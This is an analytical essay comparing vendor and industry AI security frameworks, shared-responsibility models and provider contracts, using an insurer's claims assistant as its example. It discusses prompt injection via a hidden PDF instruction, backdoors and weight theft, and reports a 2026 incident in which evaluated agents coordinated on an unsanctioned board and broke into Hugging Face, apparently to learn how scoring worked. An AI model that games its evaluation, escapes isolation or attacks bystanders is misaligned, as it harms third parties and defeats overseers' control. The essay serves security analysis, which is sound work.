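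The agent extension is a better test because many of its risks came from elsewhere. The 15 risks to the core of an agent have the same names, in the same order, as the 15 threats in OWASP's *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, which Databricks recommends as further reading. Databricks found controls for all 15, even though it didn't write the list. But a platform with tools for identity, storage, networks, logging and filtering can offer some control for almost any risk, so we would expect complete coverage whether or not Databricks had selected the risks to suit its products.

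Veuve and colleagues also say that they drew heavily on MITRE ATLAS, NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, and the company maps its whole catalog to outside standards. This is good evidence that the company didn't invent the risks, but weaker evidence that the list is complete, since a catalog can cite an outside source for every entry and still omit the items in that source that are least convenient for the vendor. To check for omissions, a reader would need to compare the outside lists against the catalog, looking especially for missing risks that begin with the provider.

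The 2025 edition does contain some signs of selection. Of its 62 risks, 21 have titles that begin with "lack of", "missing", "insufficient", "ineffective" or "poor". Many of these name the absence of a control. The risk "Missing data classification" has one control, "Classify data", and the risk "Lack of data versioning" has one control, "Version data". A reader cannot tell from such entries whether Databricks started from a danger or from a feature. Only one of the 35 agent risks has a title of this kind.

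Still, a risk defined as a missing control can be real. If an attacker corrupts a dataset and the company has kept no earlier version, it may have nothing to restore. Security specialists recommended classifying and backing up data long before Databricks existed. Such entries are flawed because they presuppose the solution. An entry about missing versions allows only one remedy, even though corrupted data could be addressed in several ways.

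A second sign is that Databricks excludes several attacks as "nascent", though it adds in a note in the 2025 edition that it may reconsider them if they become material. The excluded attacks include side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a computer's timing or power use, and evasion attacks, which alter an input slightly so that a model misreads it. For example, a few stickers on a road sign might make a car's software misidentify the sign. Permissions and logs do little against evasion. Google, by contrast, includes model evasion in its catalog and recommends training and testing models against it.

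This omission is close to the kind that would suggest commercial influence. Researchers had studied evasion for more than a decade by 2025, so "nascent" was an odd description. But Databricks disclosed the exclusion, and few of its customers may face such attacks. The edition is also inconsistent, since under prompt injection Databricks calls malicious input a significant threat and equates it with "model evasion" in MITRE ATLAS. The omission looks more like a rough decision about scope than an attempt to hide a weakness.

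The emphasis on data is harder to judge. Databricks sells a data platform, calls data the most important aspect of AI systems, and places 20 of the 62 risks, about a third, under data operations. But Google's business is much broader, and five of the 15 specific risks in its catalog, also a third, have "data" in their titles. This comparison is rough because the two groupings aren't equivalent. The risks differ more clearly in content. Google's five concern the poisoning, misuse or exposure of data. Databricks' 20 also include stale data, poor data quality and missing records of where data came from. These are problems of data management as much as security, and a data platform is well suited to solve them.

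Product launches have also changed the catalog, mainly in the descriptions. In 2025 the "Classify data" entry explained how to apply tags. By 2026 it described a Databricks product that classifies and tags tables automatically. In this case Databricks fitted a newer product to a risk it had already listed in the earlier edition.

### How do Google, Microsoft and security companies make the link?

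Google keeps its control catalog separate from its products. The catalog briefly describes each control and lists the risks it addresses and the parties who can implement it. The control for incoming prompts, for example, is to "block or restrict adversarial queries to AI models". Google sells Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and responses, but readers wouldn't learn that from the control. Separate guidance from Google Cloud helps customers implement the controls on its platform.

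This separation makes Google's catalog easier to apply to a competitor's platform, but it leaves readers to work out how to block an adversarial query. Databricks gives more practical help and more advertising in the same entry. Readers who want to know what a Google control would involve have to look elsewhere, quite possibly in Google Cloud's product guidance. The lack of product names in Google's catalog therefore doesn't prove that Google has less commercial interest in it.

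Microsoft openly connects its controls to its products. It lists a product licence beside each control, which goes a step further than Databricks' links. Customers can see which advice they have already paid for and what they would need to buy to follow the rest. Microsoft can reasonably defend this as useful information, and because it presents its security benchmark as Azure guidance, nobody should mistake the benchmark for a neutral standard.

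A company that sells only security tools has no model to improve and no platform where it can turn on protections by default, so its advice will tend to lead to an additional product. Palo Alto Networks, Databricks' partner, sells the kind of prompt-injection detection missing from Databricks' 18 controls. Such a partnership can fill a real gap, but it also gives both companies a reason to describe the risk in terms of what the combined product does.

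These businesses increasingly overlap, because companies that develop models now sell tools to protect the applications built on them. Google has Model Armor, and Microsoft has Prompt Shields, which looks for prompt injection. Databricks tests models it has developed and sells guardrails and a gateway that customers can also use with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a company may prefer to sell customers a filter rather than tell them that it could improve the model.

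Google's catalog doesn't support the concern that vendors steer readers to their own products, at least on prompt injection. Google, which trains leading models and sells a filter for them, lists three controls specifically for this risk: filtering the model's inputs, filtering its outputs, and training and testing the model to resist attacks. It names model creators among those who can do all three. None of Databricks' 18 controls involves making the model itself more resistant, perhaps because many of its customers use models that other companies trained.

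## Which risks that start with the provider do the frameworks cover?

The frameworks from Google, Databricks and CoSAI together cover all eight provider risks checked here, and for each risk at least one framework includes an action for the provider to take. No single framework covers all eight. The gaps mostly concern things a provider may lawfully decide to do, such as training on customers' conversations or changing a model that customers rely on.

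The insurer's claims assistant runs on a hosted model, so several risks start with the provider. The provider might train its next model on the insurer's claim files, keep the files for years, or let its staff read them. It might have trained the current model on unlicensed or poisoned data. The model might have flaws, such as a weakness to prompt injection, and the provider might change it without notice, so that the assistant starts rejecting claims it used to accept. A thief might copy the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The provider might suffer a break-in or go out of business, and models that the provider itself is running might do damage.

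The table counts a risk as named if a framework has an entry describing it. It records a duty if the framework assigns a model or platform provider any action on the risk, alone or with the customer. The first column draws on Google's control catalog and its *Risks*, which states who can mitigate each of SAIF's 15 risks. The Databricks column combines the 2025 edition with the 2026 extension on agents. The last column covers the duties that CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) lists for each kind of provider.

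| Provider-origin risk | Google | Databricks | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' data | Duty, if the use goes beyond consent or policy | Absent | Absent, apart from a general duty to govern data |
| Retention and staff access | Duty, if retention goes beyond policy | Duty on staff access; retention absent | Duty on retention settings; staff access absent |
| Unlicensed or tainted training data | Duty | Named | Duty |
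| Theft of model weights | Duty, shared with customers who store models | Duty, for theft by the platform's staff | Absent, apart from a general duty to secure training systems |
| Unannounced model changes | Absent | Absent | Duty to document versions and changes |
| Flaws in the model | Duty, shared | Named | Duty |
| Breach or loss of the provider | Duty for a breach; loss absent | Duty for a breach; loss absent | Duty on incident notice and uptime |
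| Harmful actions by the provider's own models | Named, with the duty on customers | Duty, limited to testing the platform | Duty, on agent platforms |

Microsoft's benchmark isn't in the table because a guide for Azure customers is unlikely to list duties for Microsoft. The benchmark advises customers to guard against poisoned models by verifying a model before deploying it, but this is hard to do. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* says most organisations will acquire a large model because training one costs so much, and will have "little or no method of determining the risks". A customer can check where a model file came from and scan it for malicious code, but can't search billions of weights for a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase will trigger.

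The non-vendor lists also leave out some risks that start with the provider. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), also known as AI 100-2, and MITRE's ATLAS both cover attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning training data and trying to copy a model. Neither has an obvious place for a provider that trains on customers' chats under its own terms, or that replaces one version of a model with another, because these involve no attacker. So when a vendor's catalog omits such risks, comparing it with NIST's and MITRE's gives no sign of commercial bias. But the comparison is a weak test, because NIST and MITRE set out to describe attacks, while a vendor's framework can include anything the vendor thinks customers should worry about. Google's, for example, includes breaches of data policy.

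### What do the frameworks ask of providers?

Google's list is the best evidence against the claim that vendors play down their own risks. It makes model creators responsible for ten of its 15 risks, four alone and six jointly with consumers. It assigns the other five to consumers alone.

The four risks that fall to creators alone are data poisoning, unauthorized training data, tampering with a model's source code or weights, and excessive handling of user data. Google describes them frankly. It says that providers often train on data collected from across the web, which an attacker can pollute without breaking into the provider's systems, and it cites research showing that this costs very little. It also warns of backdoors built into a model's architecture that survive complete retraining. Under unauthorized training data, it lists user data without proper consent, unlicensed copyrighted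 work and legally restricted data. Google has trained models on web data itself, so it faces these risks in its own business.

However, the "who can mitigate" labels are rough. Google's risk list assigns excessive data handling to model creators alone, but its control catalog matches that risk to two controls that consumers can implement, one of which only consumers can implement. If this is an error, it assigns the provider too much responsibility. Two of the five risks that Google assigns to consumers alone leave the provider with too little: denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a model with resource-intensive queries, and reverse engineering, in which someone clones a model by collecting its answers. Google's explanation of both mentions missing rate limits on the model's API, through which other software uses the model. The insurer can limit queries to its claims assistant,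 but only the provider can limit queries to the API behind it. The provider is also the main victim of reverse engineering.

In the 2025 edition of Databricks' framework, Khawaja and colleagues warn that employees or contractors of the platform vendor might access customers' private training data or models, and they attach a control on Databricks' internal access. Databricks is mainly a platform provider, and a company worried about its image might have left this risk out. They also write that the platform vendor must deal with security problems quickly and effectively. Both entries place obligations on Databricks, though a reader could also take them as reasons to choose it over a less careful rival.

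Databricks asks less of the companies that train the models it hosts. Its 2025 edition acknowledges that customers have no control over how an outside model was developed, and says using one is as dangerous as running an unknown program. It lists seven controls for weaknesses in the model supply chain. One is to reduce dependence on third-party models and data where possible, and another is to pretrain a large language model on the customer's own material. Few insurers could afford the pretraining, and Databricks sells tools for doing it. The other five are more practical, and include scanning models, testing them and restricting their outgoing connections. None of the seven requires anything of the model's creator. Databricks can't give OpenAI orders, but it could tell customers what to demand. It comes close once, under "model attribution", where it says that groups that post models must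 describe their intended use and document how they address the risks.

CoSAI goes furthest in setting out duties for model providers. They must validate the sources and licensing of their training data, trace it from its raw form to the final model, test for bias and known attacks, document limitations, and run a process for disclosing vulnerabilities. They must also sign models cryptographically, which lets customers confirm that they received the model the provider released, but not check the data used to train it. The framework also sets out what evidence each party should produce, which makes the duties easier for an outsider to check.

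CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* calls the supply chain of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) a "consistent blind spot" of shared-responsibility frameworks. It also marks the governance of training data as "not addressed" in earlier three-layer frameworks. CoSAI, a coalition made up mostly of vendors, therefore agrees with the critics about the older frameworks. It also published a correction, which companies determined to hide the subject would be unlikely to do.

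The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) already sets out a stricter version of these duties for companies that train models, with controls in 18 domains. It asks them to have independent assessors, separate from the development teams, examine their systems at least once a year and after significant changes. In its control on training data, Google asks creators to "ensure" that they are authorized to use the data, but does not call for an outside check. The Alliance tells providers to share the assessors' findings with relevant stakeholders, but its examples are senior management and compliance teams, not customers.

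### What happens to customers' data?

The frameworks treat data leakage mainly as an accident or an attack. Google distinguishes between a model revealing memorized training data, such as names and addresses, and a system leaking what users typed into it. Google's *Focus on Agents* also warns that providers may keep conversations for retraining, "creating a vulnerable database of sensitive information". The warning is fair, and it applies to Google as well as its competitors, since they share this practice.

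But Google defines excessive data handling as collecting, keeping, processing or sharing user data beyond what the relevant policies allow. The provider usually writes those policies, so if its terms permit training on conversations, that training isn't excessive, even if the customer dislikes it. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* similarly asks organisations whether they store and use the data from their own AI applications in line with users' consent and their own policies. An insurer could truthfully answer yes without knowing what its model provider does with the claim files.

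To find that out, the insurer would have to read the provider's terms. As they stood in 2025, the answer depended largely on the type of account:

- **OpenAI** trained on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched this off. It didn't train on data from its business plans or its API unless the customer agreed. It normally kept API data for up to 30 days to look for abuse.
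- **Google** let human reviewers read some conversations from personal accounts in its Gemini app, and kept the reviewed ones for up to three years even if the user deleted the originals. It told users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. For business customers of Google Workspace, it promised no human review and no training of its general models on their content without permission.
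- **Anthropic** didn't train on data from its business plans or API by default. Until the autumn of 2025 it generally didn't train on personal conversations either.

Anthropic then changed its default on training. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published in August 2025, asked people with personal accounts, free or paid, to choose whether to allow it. The switch in the notice was already set to yes. Anyone who accepted that setting also let Anthropic keep their conversations for up to five years instead of 30 days. Business accounts and the API kept their old terms.

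The change exposes the weakness in Google's definition of excessive data handling, which depends on the provider's own policy. In July 2025, training on an ordinary personal conversation with Claude, Anthropic's model, would have violated Anthropic's policy and so met the definition. By the end of the year, the policy allowed the same training for everyone who had clicked through the notice, so it no longer met the definition, even though the conversation was just as sensitive. Google's entry on unauthorized training data requires "appropriate" consent, so it might still cover this training if a switch set in advance doesn't count as appropriate consent.

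Security frameworks cover the risk of providers training on customer data only briefly, and with good reason. Their readers are organisations, and business terms generally ruled out such training by default. An insurer that pays for a business account, for example, has already removed most of the risk.

But staff also use personal accounts for work. A claims handler who pastes a claimant's medical letter into a personal chatbot account places it under the consumer terms. The vendors know this happens. Google illustrates excessive data handling with Samsung, which banned ChatGPT after source code leaked through employees' prompts. CoSAI has a section on employees' use of services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude outside approved applications. It tells organisations to set rules on which data staff may enter, watch the network for unapproved services and track what departments spend on them.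 It holds the provider accountable for "AI tool data governance" but doesn't explain what that includes. The section doesn't advise checking whether a given type of account allows training.

Commercial interest doesn't explain this omission well. A warning that personal accounts may feed a provider's training, while business accounts don't, would give customers a good reason to buy business accounts. The providers may have preferred not to draw attention to their consumer terms, but they may equally have considered data policy a matter for lawyers.

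The frameworks also contain little about who at the provider can read the data. Databricks' entry concerns *unauthorized* access by the platform's staff, so it doesn't cover authorized review. Google tells model creators to minimise internal access to datasets, but authorized review is hard to fit under that advice. Providers have sound reasons for some of this review, since people must sometimes look at flagged conversations to catch criminals. Customers with professional duties of secrecy still need to know that it happens and how long the provider keeps what its reviewers have seen.

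A court can order a provider to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered personal accounts and API customers who had no agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. OpenAI said the obligation ended that September. Neither Google's list nor Databricks' includes this risk. Customers can reduce it only by sending less data or by negotiating an agreement that the provider will not store it, and a framework could recommend both as security measures.

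### Stolen weights and changed models

Weight theft is a poor test of commercial bias because the provider is the first to suffer from it. A thief who copies a leading model gets for free what may have cost its creator hundreds of millions of dollars, so a vendor acting only in its own interest would rank this risk near the top. Google lists the risk and gives the leak of Meta's Llama model as an example. It notes that a saved model file is small enough that its size would not be a major obstacle to a thief. It assigns responsibility for the risk to model creators, and to consumers who store models themselves.

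Databricks lists 13 controls against model theft, nearly all of them ways for customers to protect models they have built on its platform. CoSAI lists no specific duty to prevent the theft of weights, although several of its members own some of the world's most valuable weights. CoSAI's general duty to secure training infrastructure may be meant to cover this. Some members have made commitments elsewhere. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter security standard from its own safety policy, designed to make the model's weights harder to steal.

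Model theft can also harm customers. Someone who has stolen the weights can search for jailbreaks without the provider noticing, then use them against every application built on the model. If a customer had fine-tuned the stolen model on its own files, the thief may also obtain some of what those files contain.

Unannounced model changes are a better test of commercial influence, because they cost customers money and a provider could cheaply reduce the harm by giving notice. Suppose an insurer spends two months checking that its assistant treats claims correctly. If the provider then updates the model under the same name, the insurer has checked a model it no longer uses. No attack has occurred, but the new model may be worse at reading claims, even if it is better on average.

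A model's behavior can change substantially between versions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The result shows that a customer who relied on one ability could lose it within three months, although the task is too narrow to show that the model had become worse in general.

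Google's 15 risks include unauthorized changes to a deployed model, but not changes that the provider itself makes. Databricks lists "model drift", but the three causes it gives are all changes in data, not updates to the model: the thing to be predicted changes, the inputs change, or someone alters how the data is collected. Databricks must know about the risk of provider updates, because Zaharia is one of its founders and its chief technology officer. Customers who used controls in its catalog such as automated evaluation and tracking a model's performance over time would probably notice a change, but only after it had taken effect.

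Only CoSAI gives the provider a duty here, to keep version records and document changes. Those records would let the insurer find out what had happened, but CoSAI doesn't oblige the provider to announce a change in advance or to keep the old version running while customers test the new one. Many providers let customers stay on a dated version of a model until it is retired, so the frameworks could easily advise customers to use a fixed version and rerun their tests before moving to the next. Even a framework written purely for customers could include both steps, so the choice of reader doesn't explain the omission. But the NIST and MITRE lists don't cover the subject either, so the omission may reflect a habit among security specialists of looking for attackers.

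### Did any framework anticipate the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring worked. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California has since sued the company over it.

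A provider's own models harmed another company during a test the provider was running. The frameworks already covered some of the models' behaviour, but not the possibility that it would happen during a provider's own test.

Google's list includes "rogue actions", meaning unintended actions by an agent, whether or not an attacker causes them. Google says the accidental kind is "sometimes known as misalignment" and gives a minor example, in which an agent emails the wrong "Mike" and gives away private data. It assigns the whole risk to model consumers, along with the three controls it lists specifically for agents: user approval, limited permissions and logging. This makes sense for the email example, because the deployer can require confirmation before any email goes out. Limited permissions also help whatever the cause of the bad behaviour.

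Google's general rule assigning rogue actions to consumers is the weakest assignment in its list. Misalignment arises largely in training, which the deployer neither controls nor sees, and Google is among the companies that research how to prevent it. The assignment also conflicts with Google's control catalog, which lists output filtering as a control for rogue actions and says that model creators can apply it too. Google defines consumers as those who build products and applications with a model. OpenAI's internal evaluation in July was neither, so it did not make OpenAI a consumer of its own models and thereby subject to the three agent controls.

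Two Databricks entries are relevant. The one on "rogue agents" covers malicious or compromised agents that operate outside normal monitoring, and lists ten controls. Several fit the July incident well, including isolation, divided networks and restricted outgoing connections. The entry on misaligned and deceptive behaviour covers harmful actions triggered by an input that exploits the agent's reasoning. Both descriptions suggest an outside attacker, but METR's account of the agents' motive doesn't involve one. Databricks comes closer to that account in a passage on "discovery and traversal", where an agent reaches data it was never meant to access simply because it is looking for a way to finish its task, but the damage stays within the customer's own systems.

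CoSAI says people must be able to stop any autonomous agent immediately. It also recommends recording messages between agents and attempts to cross boundaries, and both records would have been useful in the July incident. It assigns this work to the companies that build and run agent applications. Of the frameworks described so far, Cisco's matches the incident most closely, because its category for failures of autonomy includes agents that game the measure of their success. The second version of Cisco's framework is undated, so it is unclear whether the company foresaw such an incident or learned from it.

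Google and CoSAI both tell model providers to test their models by attacking them. Neither Google's 24 controls nor CoSAI's duties for model providers mention protecting outsiders during these tests. Google's risk list does cite Hugging Face, but its example is an attacker uploading a malicious model that could have tampered with other people's models on shared computers. All three frameworks divide duties between the companies that supply AI and the companies that use it, which leaves no obvious place for a bystander who is attacked.

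Model providers discuss the risk of misaligned models in their frontier safety policies, which commit them to testing and restricting their most capable models. By 2025, Google DeepMind's policy covered models that might deceive people or undermine human control. The company can therefore say it hasn't hidden the risk, but a security team that relied on SAIF would conclude that it was responsible for handling a misaligned agent itself.

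## How do shared-responsibility models divide the risk?

Google lists rogue agents as the customer's responsibility. A shared-responsibility model assigns responsibility for each part of an AI system, and Microsoft, the Cloud Security Alliance and CoSAI have each published one. These models divide the work of security, but contracts determine who pays when security fails. The standard contracts of Anthropic and OpenAI leave nearly all of the loss with the customer, except in copyright disputes.

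### From the cloud to AI

A company that ran its own servers had to secure everything, from the server room to its employees' passwords. When companies began renting computing power from cloud platforms, the provider took over securing the building and the machines, and each side needed to know where the provider's responsibility ended. That depended, as it now does for AI, on how complete a service the customer rented. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) provides computing power and storage, on which customers run their own software. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds ready-made components for building applications. Software as a service (SaaS) provides a finished application.

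Microsoft argues that companies that run everything themselves often leave security work undone for lack of resources, and that moving to the cloud lets them hand the daily part of it to the provider. This is a sales argument, but it is largely sound, since a small insurer is unlikely to patch its servers as reliably as a provider that specializes in this work.

*Generative AI* (Manral, 2023) extends the cloud's shared-responsibility model to AI. Vishwas Manral founded the security company Precize and is a fellow of the Cloud Security Alliance, which published the proposal on its blog. Under the proposal, a customer that rents only infrastructure chooses a model, trains it further, and secures both the model and its training data. If the provider hosts the model, the provider secures both, and the two sides share responsibility for filtering prompts.

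Manral's treatment of finished applications is odd because it still makes the customer responsible for application security and "a lot of the prompt filtering", although Manral notes that such products hide the model and its training from the customer. A company that subscribes to an AI feature in its office software can't rewrite the application. It can control which employees use the feature and what they paste into it, which may be all Manral meant. The post was a first attempt at a common vocabulary, and Manral asked readers for comments.

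Microsoft's shared-responsibility model for AI has three layers. The platform layer runs the AI model and filters harmful requests and answers. The application layer connects the AI model to data and other software, and inspects what passes between them. The usage layer covers people, including their accounts, devices and the rules they have to follow. Security duties generally fall on whoever performs the tasks in a layer, but a provider can shift a duty to the customer through product design. If the provider makes a filter optional, for example, the customer has to know about it and switch it on.

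Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products such as Copilot, to move to its hosted AI services only if those fall short, and to build their own models only if they have deep expertise. The advice suits Microsoft, which sells both Copilot and the hosted services. But Microsoft says it recommends finished products because they leave it with the most security work. A vendor that mainly wanted to avoid that work would recommend the opposite. Microsoft's shared-responsibility model describes filters around the AI model and protection for the infrastructure, but doesn't assign responsibility for weaknesses in the AI model that the filters miss.

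The cloud comparison is popular, and ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends it as a blueprint for AI accountability. But it has a limit. In an ordinary cloud service, the provider's and customer's failures are usually separate, so a stolen customer password is little evidence of a problem with the provider's hardware. A successful prompt injection involves failures on both sides, because the application let the attacker's text reach the model and the model followed it.

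CoSAI's members considered adopting Microsoft's model or working with the Cloud Security Alliance on Manral's model. Their early proposal, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, faults Microsoft's model for omitting industry and regional rules and for predating agents. It estimated that writing a new model would take "a week or two", but CoSAI (2026) later reported that the group had spent a year on it.

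### Doing the work, answering for it and paying

"Responsible" can mean several things in a table of duties. CoSAI borrows a distinction from project management between the responsible party, who does the work, and the accountable party, who answers for the result. For an agent that a person must be able to stop, CoSAI makes the application's developer responsible for building the stop mechanism. The organisation that uses the agent is accountable for the rules on when to stop it and for training staff.

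Neither role determines who pays. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed, and the airline had to pay the passenger $812.02. In CoSAI's view, nobody at the airline had clearly been in charge of what the chatbot could promise. A table of duties might have prevented the mistake, but once the chatbot had made it, the passenger had a claim against the airline however the airline and its suppliers had divided the work. Any claim by the airline against a supplier would have depended on their contract.

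### CoSAI's layers and the one-party rule

Version 1.0 of CoSAI's framework, dated 26 May 2026, has five layers and four operating models. The operating models are the three from cloud computing plus a platform for building agents, which CoSAI calls Agent-PaaS. The table shows how CoSAI describes the customer's part in each combination of layer and operating model.

| Layer | What it covers | AI-SaaS | AI-PaaS | Agent-PaaS | IaaS |
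|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Regulation, governance, rules for staff | Shared | Customer-owned | Customer-owned | Customer-owned |
| Information | Data, access to it, staff use of outside AI tools | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Application | Software that connects the model to data and tools | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Platform | Hosting and running the model | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
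| Model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Not applicable | Model evaluation | Shared | Customer-owned |

CoSAI labels the provider's part "Provider-managed" in all 20 combinations, which contradicts its own definitions in the seven that are also labeled "Customer-owned". "Provider-managed" means that the provider owns and operates the layer, while "Customer-owned" means that the customer has full accountability and the provider supplies no default controls.

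A more generous reading, which CoSAI's appendix supports, is that each label covers only that party's portion of the layer. For an application on rented infrastructure, for example, the provider's portion is managing access to the infrastructure. But customers can't tell from the main table alone where the provider's portion ends, even though such a table is meant to show them.

The detailed tables in the appendix are better because they follow the framework's central rule that each component should have exactly one accountable party. Across four tables, CoSAI lists 17 components, such as identity management, application safety systems and computing infrastructure. The deploying organisation is accountable for seven, the application developer for four and the various providers for six. An insurer that builds its own assistant is both deployer and developer, so it would be accountable for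 11.

This doesn't show that CoSAI favours providers. Four of the deploying organisation's seven components concern its employees' use of outside AI tools, which no provider could supervise. CoSAI also makes the model provider accountable for further training and customisation of a model, even though the application developer does that work. An insurer that trained a model badly on its own claim files could cite this entry to blame the provider. The entry may be a mistake, but it hurts several of CoSAI's own members.

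The rule was meant to prevent shared accountability, but it fails to do so for the most autonomous agents. CoSAI sorts agents into six levels, from L0, where the system only provides information, to L5, where it makes decisions across several areas and people review them afterwards. At L0 and L1 the user or the user's organisation is accountable for what the agent does, because a person starts every action. At L2 and L3 the application developer is accountable. At L4 and L5 the developer shares accountability with the provider of the agent platform, and people are slowest to notice mistakes made by these systems.

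### One prompt injection, four accountable parties

CoSAI tests its framework on an example much like the insurer's. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the safeguards of a company's public chatbot, and the chatbot reveals personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides accountability as follows:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
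- The platform provider answers for keeping its customers' systems apart, which limits how far the damage can spread.
- The application developer answers for the safeguards, the checks on input and the limits on access that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may read and having a plan for incidents.

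CoSAI's early proposal made model providers responsible for adversarial testing, disclosure and the model's origin. The published entry for model providers also makes them responsible for the weakness itself. Anthropic, Meta and IBM, which all develop models, contributed to the framework, but this added responsibility would be hard to explain as an attempt to protect them.

The tables partly match the example. In the platform-layer table, the model provider is accountable for "model safety and security systems", and the deploying organisation isn't involved. But a separate table divides accountability by type of prompt. It covers only three of the four operating models, and in each of them the customer is accountable for user input. The model provider is accountable only for the safety instructions built into the model.

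CoSAI's explanation of the table narrows the conflict over who is responsible for a hostile prompt. The table lists who is responsible for the "state" of each input, meaning its condition when it reaches the model. A customer can be accountable for that condition while the provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the input. These are two components, so having two accountable parties doesn't break the rule of one per component.

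The division is still awkward in practice. The chatbot in the example is open to the public, so the customer is responsible for text that a stranger typed. A company can screen such text but can't guarantee that it is harmless.

Accountability also depends on the route an attack takes, even when the instruction, the weakness and the damage are the same. If a claims handler uploads the PDF with the hidden instruction to the insurer's assistant, the PDF looks like user input, and the insurer is accountable for it. If the assistant retrieves the same PDF from a claims folder, it becomes a retrieved document. CoSAI has the insurer and the provider share accountability for retrieved documents on a hosted platform, but makes the application's developer solely accountable for them in a finished application.

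CoSAI's rule of one accountable party applies to each component or activity, so it allows four accountable parties for one incident. CoSAI says the framework shifts the question from whose fault an incident was to which layer's controls failed. This helps engineers repair the system, since each repair has an owner. It helps a finance director less, because several layers usually fail together in a successful prompt injection. CoSAI doesn't rank the four parties or say how much each contributed.

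All current models are susceptible to prompt injection to some degree, so the model provider's layer will have failed in every successful attack. Yet CoSAI doesn't limit how susceptible a model can be. It asks model providers for evidence such as model cards (documents that describe a model's training, intended use and limits) and adversarial test results. This evidence shows whether the provider looked for the weakness and disclosed it, but a provider could supply all of it and still sell a model that attackers manipulate easily.

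CoSAI's framework defines who is accountable and what evidence proves it, but explicitly leaves penalties, liability and compensation to the law and to contracts. The early proposal was more ambitious and called for the model to cover "moral and legal responsibilities" for agents. It also listed "ownership claims" among the project's drawbacks, an ambiguous phrase that may mean its drafters worried about giving people grounds for claims.

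The framework also lists benefits for vendors, including faster sales, lower support costs and a better competitive position. The support savings come from "clear responsibility boundaries", which let a provider tell a customer more quickly that a problem is the customer's own. CoSAI lists benefits for customers too, including faster answers from vendors and less blame-shifting after an incident, and both lists may be accurate. But the boundary benefits a vendor even if the vendor never pays for a failure on its own side.

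### What do the contracts do?

CoSAI tells customers to write the division of duties into their vendor contracts and to make sure those contracts cover compensation. A large bank may be able to negotiate this, but a smaller customer usually accepts the provider's standard terms by clicking a button or starting to use the service.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern business use of its models. OpenAI replaced its May 2025 services agreement with a new one on 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, the new agreement keeps the cap on liability and the exclusion of indirect losses. The details of OpenAI's exceptions below appear in both the May 2025 agreement and the version offered to US government buyers in April 2026. An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of someone else's claim against the other party.

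| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None; service and outputs come "as is" | Service will broadly match its documentation; otherwise "as is" |
| Cap on liability | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments from the 12 months before the event |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, except after gross negligence, wilful misconduct, or a breach of security or confidentiality duties |
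| Provider's indemnity for the customer | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims |
| Customer's indemnity for the provider | Claims related to the customer's inputs or data, or to prohibited use | Claims related to the customer's applications or content, or to prohibited use (May 2025 version) |

OpenAI's exception for breaches of security lets a customer claim lost profits, but the cap still applies to the total. Anthropic promises to protect customers' content with reasonable care, but its general terms also cap its liability for breaking that promise. The caps apply in both directions, so a provider normally can't recover more than a year's fees from a customer, apart from unpaid bills and the indemnities.

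Intellectual property indemnities are the main evidence that providers will pay for their own faults. Anthropic's covers claims about the data it used to train its models, and neither company caps this protection. If an author sues a customer because the model's output copied a book, the provider takes over the defence and pays any judgment.

The exclusions narrow this protection considerably. Anthropic doesn't cover a claim to the extent it arises from the customer's inputs, changes to the output or combining the service with other companies' technology. Almost every business application combines a model with something else, so the scope of the protection depends heavily on how an arbitrator reads "arises from". Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity for outputs lapses if the customer disabled, ignored or didn't use a relevant safety feature. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright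 Commitment Required Mitigations* sets similar conditions, such as requiring customers to instruct the model to avoid infringing copyright and to prove they did so when they make a claim.

Such conditions are reasonable in principle because they encourage customers to take care. They also show that a provider can accept liability for its model while requiring customers to use certain controls. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers a similar arrangement for prompt injection in its standard terms.

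The difference has plausible reasons. The provider chose the training data, and copyright owners would probably sue it anyway. The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the customer has connected to the model, which the provider may not know. But the provider also doesn't know how widely a customer will publish a copied passage, so uncertainty about the customer's use can't fully explain the difference.

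### A $4 million leak

Suppose the insurer has paid its model provider $200,000 over the past 12 months. A hidden instruction makes the assistant email the medical files of 4,000 claimants to an attacker. The insurer spends $600,000 investigating the leak and notifying the claimants, and $2.4 million settling their claims over the leak. It also loses $1 million in profit as customers leave, for a total loss of $4 million.

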